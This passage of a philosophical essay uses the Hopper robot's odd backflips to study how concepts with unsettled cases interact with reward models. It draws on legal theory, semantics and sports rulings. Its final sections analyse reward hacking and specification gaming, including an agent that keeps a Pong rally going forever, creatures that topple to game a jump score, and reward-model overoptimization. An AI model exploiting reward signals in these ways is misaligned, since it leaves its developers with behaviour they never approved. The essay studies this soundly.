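To apply this definition to the Hopper, one has to read "feet" as "foot". The part about the axis excludes nothing, because a two-dimensional figure can turn about only one axis. The 360-degree requirement causes more difficulty, because it excludes some backflips that everybody would accept. A gymnast who is already leaning back by 20 degrees when her feet leave the floor, and who lands 15 degrees short of upright, has turned only 325 degrees in the air. Measuring the turn from standing to standing would fix this, but the odd flip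 also makes a full turn by that measure, so only the requirement of a single flight would exclude it.

There is a decent physical argument for that requirement. Ignoring air resistance, gravity is the only outside force on a body in the air, so the take-off settles the path of its centre of mass and its angular momentum, or amount of spin. Tucking in the limbs makes the body turn faster without changing its angular momentum, but touching the floor does change it, because the floor pushes back. A flight is therefore a real unit in mechanics, and the odd flip contains two flights. This is the best case for the view that words refer to the most natural candidate, and it favours the gymnasts.

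I don't think the physical facts are decisive. A triple jump contains three flights, and athletes call it one jump. We can use mechanics to find where each flight begins and ends, but not to decide whether "backflip" means a flight or a longer movement that includes flights.

In the other strange flip, the robot splits in two in mid-air. If the halves push only on each other, their common centre of mass follows the path it would have followed if they had stayed together. The equations work whether a physicist treats the halves as one system or two.

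| Question | Flip in two jumps | Flip that comes apart | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many flights were there? | Two | One | Physics |
| How far did it turn? | Half a turn each time, one turn in all | One turn for each half | Physics |
| What touched the floor on the way? | The torso | Nothing | Physics |
| Must a backflip be a single flight? | If so, this isn't one | Makes no difference | Choice |
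| Must one connected body perform it? | Makes no difference | If so, this isn't one | Choice |

Better instruments would improve the first three answers but would not change the last two. The choice is arguably not arbitrary, because people have reasons to care about flights or about connected bodies, and those reasons relate to what they want a backflip for.

### The truck on a pedestal

Lawyers have argued for decades about how far purpose can settle such questions, and their favourite example has been Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. The word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle much. Sytsma, in *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence*, describes how Lee and Mouritsen looked at 100 random uses of the word in news on the web. It meant a car or something similar in 91 of them, and never a bicycle or an aeroplane. A wider search found a few bicycles but still no aeroplanes. Sytsma warns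 against concluding that the word excludes whatever is missing from a sample. The Hopper's record is also a sample, so the absence of two-jump flips from it is no evidence that the evaluators would have excluded them.

One way to decide what the ban covers is to ask what it was for. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, reasons that if the council wanted to prevent high-speed accidents, cars are banned, bicycles may be banned, and tricycles are allowed.

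Hart thought judges needed such help only in borderline cases, where they have some discretion. Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied in 1958 that they need it in every case. He imagined local patriots who wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly in the core of the word "vehicle", yet it seems absurd to apply the ban to it. Fuller concluded that we rely on an idea of what the ban is meant to prevent even when the answer looks obvious, as when a car drives through the gate.

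The example supports a claim about rules more clearly than one about concepts. A truck on a pedestal is still a truck, and the ban's purpose affects only whether the ban covers it. Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, separated these questions by showing people pairs of possible vehicles and turning their choices into scores, much as a reward model does. Some people chose the better example of a vehicle, others the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, and others the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the sign's wording and the intention behind it affected judgements about violations.

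An evaluator who compares flips can shift between questions in the same way. If she starts by asking which clip is more like a backflip and ends by asking which she would rather the robot did, the reward model will combine two rankings, and no one will be able to tell from the record that she changed the question.

### How much purpose counts

Psychologists have measured how people weigh a rule's wording against its purpose, usually with stories in which the two conflict. Nunes and colleagues described a restaurant that bans dogs because noisy pets disturb its customers. A well-behaved guide dog violates the ban as worded without defeating its purpose, while the wording allows a badly behaved pet monkey that would disturb customers.

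In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues investigated why purpose matters by giving 127 law students in Ireland four rules, each with either a good or a bad purpose. In one story, a king sets a speed limit of 30 km/h, either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had broken the rule, with 4 as neutral.

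| Average rating | Broke neither | Broke the purpose only | Broke the wording only | Broke both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with a good purpose | 1.62 | 3.96 | 4.55 | 6.25 |
| Rule with a bad purpose | 1.83 | 2.30 | 4.55 | 4.78 |

Wording had the larger effect overall. Defeating a good purpose while obeying the wording raised the rating by more than two points, but only to about the neutral point. Defeating a bad purpose hardly changed the rating. If the students had been working out what the rule's author wanted, the king's private amusement should have counted as much as road safety. They seem to have counted purposes they approved of.

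The balance also depends on how long people have to decide. In later experiments, Flanagan and colleagues made some people answer within four seconds and made others wait before answering. Those in a hurry departed from the wording more often. The people who taught the Hopper to backflip averaged less than four seconds per comparison, so they may have judged partly by what they liked about a movement, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

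*Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*, a set of studies with 5,794 participants across 15 countries, also found that people gave more weight to wording than to purpose, and that legal experts did so more strongly. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the stories, in which a law punishes any driver whose breath contains a trace of alcohol. One driver has used mouthwash, and another has taken ecstasy and passes the test. When participants had to match a partner's answer without communicating, they relied on the wording even more. This makes sense, since two people can read the same sentence without sharing the same values. Wording gives evaluators of backflips much less help, because the only important word in their instruction is the one whose meaning is in question.

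### Which purpose, and whose

Saying that a rule's purpose settles a case also leaves open what the purpose is. In *Purposes in Law and in Life*, de Almeida, Knobe and colleagues discuss John Yates, a fisherman who had caught undersized fish and told a crew member to throw them overboard before the authorities could check. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying any "tangible object". A fish is tangible, but critics of his conviction argued that the law's purpose was to stop firms from falsifying their financial records. The main opinion in the US Supreme Court relied on that purpose.

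De Almeida and colleagues distinguish three accounts of what makes something a rule's purpose: what its makers intended, the goal that shows the rule in the best moral light, or the goal it serves in current practice. In four experiments, lawyers and laypeople mostly went by current practice, as people do with objects. This is compatible with Flanagan and colleagues' finding, which concerns how much a purpose sways people when they decide whether someone broke a rule, rather than which purpose they think the rule has.

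The second account, the best moral light, is close to the view of Ronald Dworkin. He claimed that even hard cases, in which no rule clearly applies and good lawyers disagree, nearly always have a right answer. To find it, an ideal judge would identify the sets of principles that fit past decisions well enough, then choose the one that best justifies the law as a whole. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a grandson who had poisoned his grandfather stood to inherit under the will. The law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the New York court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law, so the judges had found the answer rather than invented it.

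Critics object that judges with different moral views will choose different principles. Dworkin could reply that there can be a right answer even when judges disagree, which seems fair. But his claim also depends on how much material judges have. He thought ties would be rare in a mature legal system, where a judge can draw on thousands of decisions and a rich political morality. The Hopper's evaluators produced less than an hour's worth of comparisons. Both readings of "backflip" fit all of them, and it is hard to think of a moral principle that favours single flights. We would also need to know what the practice of judging backflips was for before we could find the reading that best justifies it.

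### A show, a contest and a demonstration

If the evaluators wanted a robot to entertain a crowd, they would have reason to accept the odd flip. The robot goes over backwards and lands on its foot, and the flip is probably funnier than a clean one. In a gymnastics contest, though, naming a movement lets evaluators compare competitors who attempt the same thing. A robot that bounces off its torso gets a second push from the floor that the others don't, which gives the evaluators reason to reject the flip.

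Christiano and colleagues wanted neither of these. They wanted to show that people can teach a machine a behaviour by comparing clips. The odd flip helps to show this only if it is what the evaluators were asking for, which depends on whether it counts as a backflip, so their purpose leads back to the original question. A different research group might want to show how inventive an optimizer can be, and for them the odd flip would be an excellent result whether or not anyone called it a backflip.

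None of these purposes helps decide whether a robot that comes apart in mid-air has done a backflip. The crowd would love the stunt, but a crowd might also love a robot that juggled, so their pleasure is a reason to include it in the show, not to announce it as a backflip. In the contest, if separating neither helps nor hinders the robot, fairness gives the judges no reason to accept or refuse the flip. For the research demonstration, the question is again circular.

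The juggling robot also casts some doubt on whether the show settled the case of the flip in two jumps, as it seemed to. A movement can be good enough for a purpose without being the thing people named, just as Fuller's truck can stay in the park and still be a vehicle. A defender of purposes could answer that evaluators only need to decide whether to reward the movement, and that they can do this from a purpose without a theory of the word. But they must first know which purpose counts. If the robot is to appear in the show on Saturday and the contest on Sunday, the same recording should be rewarded for one purpose and not for the other.

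## Whether a later decision makes the answer

Evaluators preparing the robot for both the show and the contest will have to decide what to do about the odd flip. Perhaps an unsettled case like this has no answer until someone decides it. The decision will affect what people say afterwards, but it is less clear whether it can also make what they said before true or false.

### Deciding, splitting or coining

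Shapiro and Roberts list three things that can happen when people meet a case their word doesn't cover. They may decide whether the word applies to it. The word may acquire several senses, so that the new case counts only for some speakers or only in some settings. Or people may coin new terms, as they did when medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child. We now call the first the biological mother and the second the gestational mother.

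New terms prevent confusion, but someone may still need an answer to the old question. A registrar, for example, has to know whose name to write as the mother's. In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 decided this by treating the woman who carries the child as its mother, even if the egg came from someone else.

The Hopper's team has the same options. It could rule that a flip in two jumps is a backflip, count it as one at the show but not at the contest, or call it a "bounce flip". If the team chooses the new name, it would also need to change the evaluators' instruction, which is still to pick the clip that is closer to a backflip. Otherwise the evaluators will have a name for the odd flip but still not know how to compare it with anything else.

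Shapiro and Roberts add that some open texture can remain whichever option people choose. Suppose doctors learned to move a pregnancy from one woman to another after four months. People would then have to decide separately how "gestational mother" applies. Shapiro and Roberts think deciding every possible case in advance would be hard and not particularly helpful.

### When the rule runs out

Hart held that judges have discretion in such cases, meaning the law gives them no answer and they have to choose one. His argument starts with teaching by example. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, recalls Hart's story of a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from this alone which features of the act to copy.

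Bix (1991) explains in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Hart thought putting the lesson into words does not fully solve the problem, because rules in words keep some of the weaknesses of examples. The people who ban vehicles from a park are picturing cars, buses and motorcycles. Anyone deciding whether the ban covers roller skates has to ask whether skates are similar enough to those vehicles in the respects that matter.

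Hart said that people who make rules for the future don't know everything that will happen, and that their aims are not fully formed. A council that never thought about toy cars has never decided how much noise it would accept for the sake of children's fun, so a judge can't decide a case about them by working out what the council wanted. The judge has to weigh the competing interests and make a fresh choice. Likewise, the Hopper's evaluators may never have had any preference about whether the torso could touch the floor.

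Bix argues that Hart's case for discretion is mainly about good policy and doesn't follow from the nature of language. The meaning of "vehicle" may leave skates undecided, but it doesn't settle who should decide or how. A legal system could order judges to allow everything that isn't clearly a vehicle, and they would then need no discretion about skates. Hart preferred rules that people can interpret sensibly in situations lawmakers didn't foresee. The Hopper's team could adopt a strict default too, and reject every movement that isn't clearly a backflip. The odd flip would then fail, but only because the team had chosen that default.

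### The druids and the aeroplane

Hart's judge knows that the rule does not settle the case, but in a story that the philosopher Mark Wilson published in 1982, people settle an open case without noticing that it was open. Jackman (1999) tells a version in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* about druids on an isolated island where all the birds fly and nothing else does. They call these creatures "aves". One druid, Edwin, believes that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. Nothing he has said or done with the word favours "bird" over "flying thing" as its meaning.

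Then an aeroplane arrives. If Edwin first sees it in the sky, he calls it an ave without hesitation, and when it lands and he finds that it is a machine, he concludes that some aves are not alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he thinks it is not an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that things other than aves can fly. Either way, he thinks he has learned something about the world and has always meant the same thing by "ave".

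The druid has the same past in both versions, but he learns a different fact about the aeroplane first in each. By the time he learns the other fact, he is used to classifying the aeroplane in a certain way, so he keeps that classification and gives up the belief that conflicts with it.

Something similar could happen with the odd flip. Evaluators in one laboratory first see it at full speed, when the touch of the torso looks like a bounce, and call it a backflip. When slow motion later shows that the Hopper landed on its torso, they conclude that a backflip can include such a landing. Evaluators in another laboratory have already seen the Hopper land on its torso and stay there, which they call a failed flip. When it later kicks itself up from that position, they conclude that a failed flip can still end on the foot. The evaluators within each laboratory could all agree, and neither group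 would remember making a choice.

So the feeling of having discovered an answer is poor evidence that there was one to discover. The two Edwins have exactly the same history up to the day the aeroplane arrived, so it is hard to see what could make one of them wrong about what "ave" always meant, though an epistemicist could still insist that one is. The order in which the druids saw things doesn't decide everything, since they wouldn't have called a rock an ave whatever they saw first.

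Jackman also gives a real example. Around 1820, naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a kind of zebra from Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking kind from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river, where the zebras' appearance changes gradually from one kind to the other. If they had explored the Zambezi before Zimbabwe, they would probably have concluded that Grant's zebra lives in most of East Africa and changes in appearance towards the south, and the name would then have covered the whole species.

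#### Scratching and squeezing

Order can matter even when nothing new turns up. In *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages*, a review of Wilson's later book *Wandering Significance*, Brandom (2007) explains Wilson's example of the word "hard". Hardness is roughly resistance to penetration, and different tests suit different materials. Scratching and cutting suit ceramics, squeezing suits rubber and plastics, and striking suits metals. Where the ranges of these tests overlap, the results can disagree. Someone who comes to an in-between material from the brittle side and scratches it may judge it harder than would someone who comes from the soft side and squeezes it. There may be no plain fact about which of two such materials is harder.

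Unlike Edwin, a single person can get both results in one afternoon. Engineers deal with this by stating which test produced a hardness figure. The route to a judgement about a backflip is harder to state but may matter as much. Someone who has been thinking about back handsprings may see the odd flip as a handspring done with the torso, while someone who has watched clean flips with lower and lower jumps may see it as a flip too low to get round without touching the ground.

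### Can later usage reach into the past?

Putnam argued that the meaning of "water" depends partly on its speakers' surroundings. Jackman defends temporal externalism, which adds that later usage can help fix what people meant earlier. Zebras in Kenya have striped feet, and those in Zimbabwe don't. On this view, a naturalist who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet said something true, because later naturalists kept the name for the Kenyan kind. If they had extended it to the whole species, the same sentence would have been false.

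On Jackman's view, a later usage counts only if it keeps enough of what speakers firmly believed and of how they applied the word, and no rival usage keeps significantly more. Either accepting or rejecting the unusual flip as a backflip would pass this test. If people started calling forward rolls "backflips", they would have changed what the word means.

Jackman argues that later events can settle what a word meant earlier without the future causing the past. He compares this with his own claim in 1995 that Bill Clinton would be re-elected. The 1996 vote made the claim true without causing anything in 1995. Similarly, the meaning of "Grant's zebra" wasn't settled in 1820, but given how things turned out, we can now say what it meant even then.

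The comparison helps only up to a point, because anyone who predicts an election is plainly talking about a future event, whereas the naturalist was talking about zebras. The philosopher Jessica Brown's main objection is close to this one. *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (Jackman 2005) quotes and answers her objections. Brown says that people defer to experts alive today but not to future speakers, and that they don't treat evidence about future usage as relevant to whether a present statement is true. She also denies that giving every word a stable and definite meaning is always an advantage. "Bald" has no definite boundary and "gay" has changed its meaning, so a theory that said otherwise would be worse.

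Jackman replies that it depends on why the usage changes. If you learned that in three years biochemists will no longer classify a certain substance as a protein, you would probably conclude that it isn't a protein now. But if you learned that people will soon use a brand name for every product of that type, as happened with "zipper", you wouldn't think you were using the name wrongly today. He thinks people defer to later usage when it results from good reasons, as when biologists stopped calling whales fish, but not when it results from fashion or forgetfulness. "Gay" changed in the second way, so he can agree with Brown that its meaning changed.

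The protein example is convincing, probably because we assume that the biochemists will have discovered something. Edwin, by contrast, learns from the aeroplane that his two beliefs about aves can't both be true, but he has no good reason to give up one rather than the other. People who already know all the measurements likewise have no good reason to rule one way rather than the other on the odd flip. Jackman's reply therefore works best where there was something to discover, and less well in the cases that made his view interesting.

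*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* makes a different objection. It argues that if Edwin thinks he has always meant the same thing, he must have had a lasting belief about aves that already allowed for aeroplanes, and that it is absurd to credit him with one. Jussi Haukioja's defence is that speakers need only be disposed to reconsider what they have said if they learn how others will use the word. The paper replies that this disposition would itself have to rest on the same belief. That requirement seems too demanding, since people are disposed to laugh at jokes they haven't heard without having beliefs about those jokes.

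#### A question that never closes

Gary Ebbs has pointed out that later usage can divide again. *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use* (Jackman 2020) illustrates the problem with gold. Before modern chemistry, platinum passed the standard tests for gold. Chemists learned to tell them apart in the eighteenth century, when platinum was scarce, and treated it as something people had mistaken for gold. Miners found the huge South African deposits only in the 1920s. If that platinum had come into circulation before the tests existed, people might have ended up recognising two sorts of gold, as they recognise two sorts of jade. But a further surprise could always divide the usage of "gold" again, so some cases will remain undecided however much future usage we add. Ebbs concludes that usage never fixes a word's extension.

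Jackman answers by changing what it means to say that meanings are determinate. He suggests that treating a word as having a definite meaning is like promising to attend a meeting, where it is up to the speaker to make the words true, rather than like predicting snow. Speakers commit themselves to sorting out the cases that come up. This explains well why people keep making rulings, but it doesn't show that the odd flip had an answer before anyone ruled on it, since one can promise to settle a question that is still open.

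Reinikainen (2022), in *Meaning in time*, holds that the past fixes meanings and the future does not, and asks how a later norm could succeed or fail in applying to an earlier use. He discusses the sociologist David Bloor, who thinks that people create meaning as they go from one case to the next. Instinct, training, purposes and other people influence each step, but nothing in the concept itself compels it. If that is right, there was no answer to whether even the Hopper's cleanest flip was a backflip until someone called it one. The odd flip would be special only because training and instinct lead people to different answers about it, whereas they lead everyone to the same answer about a clean flip.

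According to Jackman, Wilson drew a more modest conclusion from his own examples, which was that what people meant earlier was indeterminate and later events made the word more definite. This fits the odd flip well. Whether it counted as a backflip had no answer before the ruling, and has one afterwards for anyone who accepts the ruling. Most earlier statements are unaffected. If someone said last week that the Hopper had done fifty backflips, and all fifty were clean, that was true then and would be true under either ruling.

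### Naming, pricing and banning a flip

Sports federations often rule on new movements, and their rule books separate questions that an evaluator answers all at once when choosing between two clips. The International Gymnastics Federation's Code of Points lists the recognised elements and gives each a difficulty value. A gymnast who invents an element submits it, and a technical committee assigns it a provisional value. The element enters the Code under her name once she has performed it successfully at an official competition such as the World Championships.

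In 2021 Simone Biles landed a vault called the Yurchenko double pike, which has two backward somersaults, at a meet in the United States. It had a provisional value of 6.6. It received her name only after she did it at the 2023 World Championships, by which time its value had fallen to 6.4. The federation decided the vault's name and changed its value although the vault itself was the same, but these decisions did not affect whether she had done two backward somersaults in 2021.

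The value can also reflect risk as well as difficulty. In 2019 the federation gave Biles's new dismount from the balance beam a lower value than she and her supporters expected. It explained that it had also considered the risk to gymnasts who might try the dismount before they were ready. Sometimes the federation forbids an element altogether. It eventually banned the Thomas salto, a twisting backward somersault that ends in a roll instead of a landing on the feet, because it was so dangerous, and nobody had to deny that it was a somersault.

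Figure skating has a simpler history of the same kind. Terry Kubicka did a backflip at the 1976 Winter Olympics, and the International Skating Union then banned the move, which its rules describe as a somersault type jump. People usually attribute the ban to the danger and to skaters landing backflips on two feet, when a proper skating jump ends on one. At the 1998 Olympics, Surya Bonaly landed hers on one blade. That answered the second complaint, but the move was still illegal and the judges marked her down.

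Adam Siao Him Fa did backflips in competition in early 2024 and accepted a two-point deduction each time. That June the Union took somersault type jumps off its list of illegal elements, reasoning that they were spectacular and that forbidding them no longer made sense. The backflip still earned no points of its own, so at first it could only help a skater through the marks for the programme as a whole.

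Between 1976 and 2024, the rules changed on whether the move was allowed and what it was worth, but everyone agreed throughout that it was a backflip. A ruling on permission also applies only from the date it takes effect. Bonaly's 1998 backflip still counts as illegal, and legalising the move didn't restore her marks. It would be very odd, though, to say that her flip became a backflip on a certain date.

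A gymnastics committee could describe the odd flip, give it its own entry, and then set a value for it or forbid it, without ever asking whether it was a backflip. People did something similar when they coined "gestational mother". In the Hopper's training, an evaluator who worried that the odd flip might damage the robot would give the same label as one who believed that a backflip takes one jump.

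### Rules with decided cases

Courts deal with new cases by adding each decision to the precedents that later judges use alongside the rule. Caputo thinks AI developers should do the same. He compares a model's training data to precedent because both record past decisions that someone has to extend to new situations.

Developers already use written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an AI system compares pairs of answers using a list of principles, and its choices replace many human ones. The principles can be very general. When researchers told a model to do what is good for humanity, the instruction worked better than they might have feared, but they noted that the model had to interpret the phrase for itself.

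A team at the University of Washington proposed using cases instead. They took questions from an online forum for legal advice, wrote several possible AI responses to each, and asked legal experts which they preferred and what would change their minds. The experts mentioned features such as where the user lived and whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then produced variations on each case, for example by changing someone's age, and members of the public judged the responses. When Caputo described the project, the team had not yet trained a language model on these cases.

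Caputo points out a difficulty that goes back to the example of the father's hat. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, and a list of decided cases doesn't show which similarities matter in the next one. If experts alone decide, the answer is limited to what they think of. Caputo would have people choose a principle such as fairness, look at situations that a language model generates from it, say whether the principle applies in each, and give their reasons. People who started from different principles will sometimes agree about a case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, and thinks much of the law rests on such agreements.

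This would probably make a model more predictable in the sort of situation someone thought to vary, but it is less promising for open texture. Changing a user's age helps to find where people draw a line on a familiar scale, which is a problem of vagueness. In his earlier paper, Caputo notes that it is unclear how to get language models to cover the whole range of a word's possible meanings, since they may tend to produce cases near its ordinary core. Asked to vary a backflip, a model could easily change the height and speed of the jump and never produce a landing on the torso. Someone could ask it for stranger cases, but there is no end to those, and people can rule on only a limited number.

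#### What a precedent settles

Suppose the Hopper's team rules that the odd flip is not a backflip. This at least settles what to say if the robot does the same thing again. How much more it settles depends on the team's reason, and different reasons could lead to the same ruling.

| Next movement | If the reason was that the torso touched the floor | If the reason was that it took two jumps |
|---|---|---|
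| The torso brushes the floor in the middle of a single jump | Not a backflip | Nothing against it |
| The Hopper kicks off a low ceiling halfway round | Nothing against it | Unclear whether the kick is a second jump |
| The body comes apart in mid-air and rejoins before landing | Nothing against it | Nothing against it |

A ruling would leave all three movements open unless it gave a reason. A reason decides some of them, but its wording can have unsettled cases too, as the kick off the ceiling shows for "jump". The flip that comes apart is as open as before. "Nothing against it" means only that this precedent doesn't exclude it, not that it is a backflip.

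Bix describes the same pattern in Hart's account of law. Once a doubtful case has come up often enough, people agree about it and it becomes a plain case, but new doubtful cases soon arise. Precedents are still very useful because most cases in practice resemble earlier ones. Without them, a team training a robot would have to judge every clip from scratch, which would take too long.

### Old labels under a new ruling

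A team that makes a ruling after months of training already has labels from earlier comparisons. Suppose ten of those comparisons were between an odd flip and a stumble, and the evaluators preferred the stumble in seven. The team now rules that the odd flip is a backflip and should win such comparisons. It collects ten new labels, all in favour of the odd flip, and adds them to the old ones.

The odd flip has now won 13 comparisons out of 20. Leaving aside other clips and the allowance for random answers, the reward model will fit these labels best if the odd flip leads the stumble by

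$$\ln\frac{13}{7} \approx 0.62$$

points, which gives it a 65 per cent chance of being preferred. Nobody ever held that view of it. Most of the evaluators used to prefer the stumble, and the team now firmly prefers the odd flip. To reach 95 per cent by adding labels, the team would need 130 new ones instead of ten. Reversing the seven old labels would do it with none.

Whether those seven labels were mistakes depends on the earlier dispute. A temporal externalist could say that the evaluators were wrong all along, if there were good reasons for the ruling. On Wilson's view, their labels were neither right nor wrong when they made them. The team may replace the labels either way, because it wants a reward model that follows the new standard. But it would be unfair to mark those seven evaluators down as unreliable, and unwise to give their other labels less weight, for contradicting a ruling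 that nobody had yet made. Dworkin similarly complained that judicial discretion punishes people for breaking a rule invented after they acted. In contrast, an evaluator who preferred the stumble because she missed the end of the clip made a mistake regardless of the ruling.

The ruling doesn't fully determine the new labels either, because evaluators are still comparing clips. The team has to decide how a backflip in two jumps ranks against a clean jump that falls just short of a full turn, and its ruling on the odd flip helps very little with that.

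A court can leave a question open until somebody brings a case, but the reward model scores the Hopper's odd flip the first time it happens. If the score is high, the robot may have practised the flip thousands of times before anyone on the team sees it.

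## Whether open texture makes optimizing agents diverge from what people want

If the Hopper practises the odd flip thousands of times before anyone sees it, the reason is a score that no person gave. The same could happen to any agent that learns from human judgement, which suggests an argument that such agents will diverge from what people want:

1. The concept leaves some possible behaviours unsettled.
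2. The reward model scores those behaviours anyway.
3. Strong optimization favours them.
4. No evaluator's verdict supports their scores.
5. People care how some of these cases turn out.

If the first four premises are true, a strongly optimized agent will act on answers nobody gave. The fifth makes this a problem.

Anyone who accepts that concepts can have gaps will probably grant the first two premises, since a reward model scores every movement. The score for an unfamiliar movement can depend on which network the developers happened to train, as *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) also notes.

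The fourth premise needs a little care, because nobody judged the stiff-legged flip either. The evaluators' verdicts still support a high score for the flip, since it clearly falls under the concept they were applying. In an unsettled case, though, their verdicts support a high score no more than a low one. The third and fifth premises are therefore the most doubtful.

### Picking the best of ten thousand

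Suppose an optimizer generates candidate behaviours and keeps the highest-scoring one. Of the behaviours it can generate, 99 per cent resemble ones that people have judged, and 1 per cent don't. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the same average, but scores in the second group spread three times as widely because no human judgments constrain them. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the Hopper.

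With $N$ candidates, the chance that the winner is unjudged is

$$P_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 0.01\, f(x)\, F(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

where $f(x)$ describes how likely an unjudged behaviour is to score $x$, and $F(x)$ is the chance that a random candidate scores less than $x$. In words: take the chance that one candidate is unjudged and beats all the others, and add this up over the $N$ candidates.

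| Candidates | Unjudged ones, on average | Chance that the winner is unjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 100 | over 99.9% |

Among 10,000 candidates, about 9,900 are judged and a hundred are unjudged. If a point is one standard deviation of the judged scores, the best judged candidate will typically score about 3.8 points above average, and the best unjudged one about 7.5. The optimizer selects for extreme scores, not novelty, and most of the extreme scores belong to the small unjudged group because its scores are more widely spread.

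The result depends heavily on that spread. If both groups had the same spread, an unjudged behaviour would win 1 per cent of the time, however many candidates there were. The result depends less on the average. If unjudged behaviours scored three points lower on average, perhaps because most strange movements look like stumbles, one of them would still win about two-thirds of the time among 10,000 candidates.

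A reward model could in principle be more cautious. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse an idealised learner for which the value of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve. Comparing some responses then reveals nothing about the rest, so the learner's best estimate for an uncompared response is the average. An optimizer using these estimates would never prefer an unjudged response to a judged one that looked better than average. But such a reward model could not have taught the Hopper much, because training the robot to do better than it already has requires giving high scores to some movements that nobody has seen.

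The calculation also concerns *unjudged* behaviours, while the third premise is about *unsettled* ones. If a tenth of the unjudged behaviours are unsettled, and their scores spread like the others, then the winner among 10,000 will be unsettled only about one time in ten. The rest of the time, anyone who looked could classify it. Unsettled behaviours might win more often than this, because a movement with most of the usual features of a backflip should outscore one with hardly any. The odd flip includes a full backward turn and a landing on the foot, and a reward model has probably learned to score both highly. Still, the selection effect explains plain mistakes at least as well as it explains cases that nobody can classify.

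### Endless rallies and falling towers

Real optimizers have often produced behaviour their designers didn't expect. But an example of this supports the argument from open texture only if the concept left open whether it covered the behaviour. If the behaviour plainly violates the concept, then the concept already settled the case, and the reward model or formula failed to capture that.

The Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept a rally going forever. This is a plain violation, and not an unsettled case, because Pong is scored by points and a player who never wins one is not winning. The agent's reward model was trained only on comparisons of early play, and Christiano and colleagues trace the failure to situations the agent reached later, which had rarely come up in those comparisons.

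A creature that somersaulted when it was supposed to jump looks like a more promising example. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use simulated evolution as an optimizer. One of them, Peter Krcah, bred creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that scored well by standing still.

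Krcah then changed the measure to the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold by evolving into a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Lehman and colleagues describe this as somersaulting "without jumping at all", which makes it another plain violation. Krcah wanted a high jump, and this creature got its score by toppling over, although the fact that it kicks off from the ground could be used to argue for open texture. The experiment also had no evaluators, since a formula chose which creatures would breed, so it illustrates the difficulty of specifying a jump in a formula more than any gap in the concept.

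An earlier experiment in the same collection comes closer to an unsettled case. In the 1990s Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or move like snakes. Many instead evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and some added somersaults to travel further. They weren't walking, but it is less clear whether falling a long way counts as locomotion. Sims didn't have to decide, because he changed the test so that creatures had time to fall before scoring began.

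Another optimizer designed a set of lenses that met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as the best known designs, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody wanted that lens, though the word "lens" clearly covers it, so a behaviour can be unwelcome even when the concept clearly applies.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. Judging by the stories, though, open texture seems seldom needed to explain it.

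### Scores that keep rising

Larger experiments have measured what happens as optimization gets stronger. The best known is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (fitted numbers) in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons between written answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, optimized a language model against each of them, and used the gold model to score the results.

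At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. With $d$ for the square root of this divergence, the gold score for picking the best of $n$ answers followed

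$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, so an optimizer that goes twice as far as it should loses everything it gained. The researchers worked out the formula using up to 1,000 answers at a time, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

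They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may learn to reward length, even when answers become far too long. This supports the third premise for unjudged behaviour. But the gold model gives every answer a definite score, so the experiment contains no unsettled cases. The gold model is also a network trained on people's preferences, so its low score for a very strange answer may have no more support from human verdicts than the smaller model's high score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

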